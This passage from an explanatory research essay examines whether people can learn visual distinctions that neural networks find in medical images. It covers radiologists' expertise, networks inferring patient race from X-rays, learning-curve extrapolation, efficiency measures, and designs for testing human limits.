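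There is good evidence for the correlation of 0.26, but weaker evidence that feedback raised it. A conventional test of the difference between 0.26 and 0.11 gives a p-value of about 0.23. Smithson and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 8.3, which, starting from even odds, means an 89% chance that the correlation is higher with full feedback. The retinal study also found a link only while people were getting feedback.

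Even if the link is real, it is too weak to help much in choosing learners. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in accuracy. If a trainer chose the top fifth of applicants by object recognition, their average accuracy would be only about 0.36 standard deviations above the average for all applicants. Testing people on the task itself, as Chen and colleagues did with hip fractures, should work better. Some visual skill also seems to be specific to one kind of image. In *Using scene proximity judgments to study food-specific recognition ability*, a 2026 study of about 200 people, scores on one food-recognition test predicted scores on another, even after the researchers controlled for general object recognition and skill with street scenes.

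Most of the evidence suggests that years of looking at images do not make radiologists better at looking in general, which weakens a trainer's case for recruiting them instead. *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*, a review, concludes that their expertise is specific to medical images. *Effects of visual art observation on technical skills in novice healthcare learners*, another review, reports that radiologists' skill carried over to finding faint dots in artificial X-rays, but not to finding targets hidden in pictures of scenes.

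Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. *Influence of radiology expertise on the perception of nonmedical images* (Kelly, Rainford and colleagues, 2017) tested 20 doctors, from interns to senior radiologists, who searched three maps for hospital symbols and three displays for an odd shape. The groups did not differ significantly, but the tasks were too easy to reveal a difference in accuracy, since every group found at least 5.6 of the six symbols on average and everybody found the odd shapes. The groups were also too small to reveal a modest difference in speed.

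Wincza, Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, found a difference between experts and students that extended beyond medical images. They tested 44 radiologists, trainee radiologists and radiographers who report on scans, along with 107 students, on four illusions of size. In one, a circle looks larger when surrounded by small circles than by large ones. The experts correctly picked the larger circle 49% of the time and the students 29%. The experts also did better on two of the other three illusions, though on one of these only when the difference in size was large.

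The researchers attribute this to training in ignoring irrelevant surroundings. However, experts who had more years of experience or read more images a day did no better than other experts. Radiography students did about as well as psychology students, so the researchers argue that radiographers did not start out with better vision, but they compared only 12 students from each group. People who resist these illusions may still be more likely to take up the work.

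None of these studies measured how fast radiologists learn a new distinction, which a trainer would need to know. The retinal experiment measured this for ophthalmologists, who gained no more from the lesson than complete beginners.

### Patients' race in X-rays

Some networks use signals that perhaps no person can learn to recognize. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to infer patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White) from medical images. The networks achieved an AUC of 0.91–0.99 on X-rays, including chest X-rays from hospitals they had not trained on. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from such images. The researchers treat race as a social category, not a biological one, which makes it more surprising that networks can infer it from an X-ray.

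The researchers could not find the source of the signal. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Among patients with no abnormal findings, the networks still reached about 0.94. Removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, to hide differences in bone density, had little effect on performance. In most cases, the networks performed nearly as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it.

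The researchers also trained networks on filtered X-rays. A low-pass filter blurs an image, and accuracy fell substantially only when the blurring was severe. A high-pass filter removes gradual changes in brightness and keeps fine detail. With strong high-pass filtering, the networks still did well on images that the researchers and radiologists could not recognise as X-rays.

People may still be able to learn to use the signal. They can sort pictures into two groups without knowing what the pictures show, as long as they can see a difference between the groups, and even meaningless textures can look different from each other. The filtered images may have looked blank only because their contrast was low, which software could correct. Some of the signal remained when the researchers shrank the X-rays to four pixels by four. People can easily see 16 grey squares, though they might need many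 examples to learn what distinguishes one group from the other. All the reported experiments tested models, and nobody seems to have trained people on the task.

Later work has explained part of the signal. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) reduced each X-ray to the share of pixels at each level of grey. From these shares alone, a model distinguished Black from other patients with an AUC of 0.77, a d′ of about 1.05. Gichoya and colleagues had found that average brightness was no use, so the information must lie in how the greys are distributed. People can't count pixels, but they can see that one picture has more contrast than another, so a teacher would have to find out whether contrast or some other visible property carries the same information.

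Some of the signal may come from how staff take the X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by William Lotter that found view position to be a major contributor. View position includes, for example, whether the X-rays pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front. In *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an automated system compared X-rays that a network had confidently classified as showing White patients with those it had confidently classified as showing Asian patients, and described the differences in words. The descriptions mostly concerned medical devices, such as the position of a breathing tube, and how often the X-rays looked normal.

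Shen and colleagues conclude that networks infer race largely from non-biological clues such as devices in the image, but they did not test whether the network's answers changed when the devices were missing. A system that describes images in words is also likely to miss a subtle texture. Gichoya and colleagues divided the image into nine parts and got good results from most of the parts alone, which devices can hardly explain. Their networks also worked when all the training images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, although staff at one hospital can still position patients differently. The signal is probably a mixture of biological and non-biological clues, and people who learned to detect it might be learning more about hospital routines than about bodies.

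### Extrapolating a learning curve

A flat learning curve is weak evidence for a limit, as two imaginary learners show. Both start at a d′ of 0, and t is the number of trials:

Learner A: d′ = 1.0 × (1 − e^(−t/200))

Learner B: d′ = 0.9 × (1 − e^(−t/180)) + 1.6 × (1 − e^(−t/15,000))

Learner A picks up one cue quickly and has nothing more to learn. Learner B picks up nearly the same cue about as quickly, but also learns something else very slowly, the way a chick sexer learns the rare types.

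| Trials | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 400 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 800 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| 20,000 | 1.00 | 2.08 |
| Asymptote | 1.00 | 2.50 |

Over the first 800 trials, the curves are never more than about 0.02 apart. A researcher would need a test of about 60,000 images to distinguish them reliably at that stage. Fitting the usual three-parameter curve to either learner's early results would give an asymptote close to 1, and the margin of error might be small because the formula does not include a second, slower process. Yet learner A would end at 76% correct in forced choice and learner B at 96%.

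Longer training is an easier solution than more precise testing. By 5,000 trials the gap is 0.35, which a study with 20 or 30 people could detect. The appendicitis students did 800 trials in about two hours, and at that pace 5,000 would take 12 or 13 hours. Of the studies in the table, only the one at York trained people for that many trials, and it didn't give them locations. Even 5,000 trials would be too few to detect learning ten times slower than learner B's, so researchers can rule out only gains that appear at a stated speed or faster.

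### Comparing people with a model

A d′ of 0.6 is poor if a model reaches 2.7 on the same images, but excellent if 0.6 is all they allow. Vision researchers deal with this by calculating efficiency:

efficiency = (d′ of people / d′ of the model)²

Efficiency is the squared ratio of people's d′ to the model's. The ratio is squared because d′², unlike d′, adds up across independent pieces of evidence. People with an efficiency of 0.25 do as well as the model would with a quarter of its evidence.

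After the retinal lesson, people's efficiency was about 0.05 relative to the strongest network. Relative to the small network that supplied the clues, it was between 0.45 and 1, depending on which set of photographs that network was scored on. After 640 images, the best hip-fracture novices had an efficiency of about 0.7 relative to GoogLeNet and 1.1 relative to AlexNet. Efficiency can exceed 1 because a trained network doesn't necessarily use all the information in the image. An efficiency figure therefore means little without the name of the model, and it will fall when people are compared with a better one.

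Researchers can also use the measure to see how much of a network's performance a verbal description captures. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a formula similar to Yamashita and colleagues' had an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Relative to the strongest network, that is an efficiency of about 0.17, so the features that researchers can name may amount to about a sixth of what the network uses. (This is only a rough guide, as are the retinal figures for people, because the scores come from different photographs.)

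People can have the same efficiency but fall short of the model for different reasons. Suppose that a model combines four equally useful, independent cues, each with a d′ of 1, for a total d′ of 2. One person uses a single cue perfectly and misses the other three. Another uses all four, but their judgements are so unsteady that their total noise has four times the variance of the model's. Both have a d′ of 1 and an efficiency of 0.25. The first person needs someone to point out the missing cues, while the second would do better by averaging their judgements over several looks at each image. Researchers could tell them apart by showing the same images twice, because the first person would give the same answers and the second would often change theirs.

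Nor does efficiency show whether people rely on the same evidence as the model, or how much further they could improve.

### How many machine concepts could people learn?

An optimist can argue that people could learn most machine-discovered visual concepts once someone had found the feature to look for. Finding the feature was apparently the hard part of sexing chicks, and an arrow probably more than doubled what students learned about appendicitis. Even with retinas, people scored about as high as the taught features allowed, so their scores were limited by the explanation rather than by their eyesight. On this view, people should learn more as tools for explaining networks improve.

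A sceptic can reply that researchers have studied only the easy cases. Nearly all the training studies taught categories that exist because experts could see them or describe them. Radiologists can detect a signal in lesion-free mammograms that has no description, but novices learned little of it. The retinal lesson covered only clues that researchers had noticed in pictures and could measure with software. Nobody has taught people whatever else the strongest networks use. Success in teaching the visible part of a signal is weak evidence about whether people can learn the rest.

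The studies give good reason to expect people to learn quickly when a cue is strong and someone can point to it, but this sample of cases can't support an estimate of how many machine concepts meet those conditions. People's low score on retinal images is not evidence of a human limit, because they have not yet had a chance to learn the stronger cues.

To estimate directly what share of a network's distinctions people can learn, researchers could list the distinctions, draw some at random, and try to teach every one they drew, including those that nobody can explain. The draw needs to be random because researchers will otherwise pick distinctions that already make sense to them. The first estimates would be rough because the samples would be small. If people learned 10 of 20 distinctions, the 95% confidence interval for the share would run from 27% to 73%.

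### What an upper bound would require

A study would first have to show that the signal reaches the learner's eyes before it could set an upper bound on how well people can learn one of these concepts. Researchers often train networks on files that hold more shades of grey, or more pixels, than a screen displays. They should therefore test the network on photographs of the screen taken from where the learner sits. If its AUC falls from, say, 0.97 on the files to 0.60 on the photographs, the learners never had access to most of the signal, and their failure is better evidence about the screen than about human vision.

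Researchers should also use the same method to teach the same people a second distinction, one that people are known to be able to learn and that is equally hard for the network. If the learners master it but stay at chance on the first distinction, lack of effort, poor software and too few trials become unlikely explanations for the failure. None of the studies in the table included such a control.

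Training would have to continue for thousands of trials, with new images for every test. Once the learning curve has been flat for a long time, the researchers should change the teaching for half of the learners. They could mark where the difference is, exaggerate it, or show the same image with and without it. The curve would have to stay flat through all of these changes.

The number of learners matters because an average can hide exceptions. If 30 people each judge 400 new images and average a d′ of 0, the study rules out a true average much above 0.05. But a single person with a d′ of 1 would raise the average by only 0.03, so the researchers must examine individual scores and retest anyone who scores well, in case the score was luck. Even if none of the 30 has learned anything, as many as 10% of people might still be able to learn.

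The most convincing evidence of a limit would be a measured threshold. Researchers could use an image generator to amplify the visual difference, teach people with the amplified images, and then reduce the amplification step by step until they fail. Suppose beginners need the difference at eight times its natural size, practice brings this down to four times, and no further practice or change of teaching brings it lower. The natural difference would then be four times too small for people to detect, which is a much more informative result than a score at chance. This limit would apply only to unaltered images.
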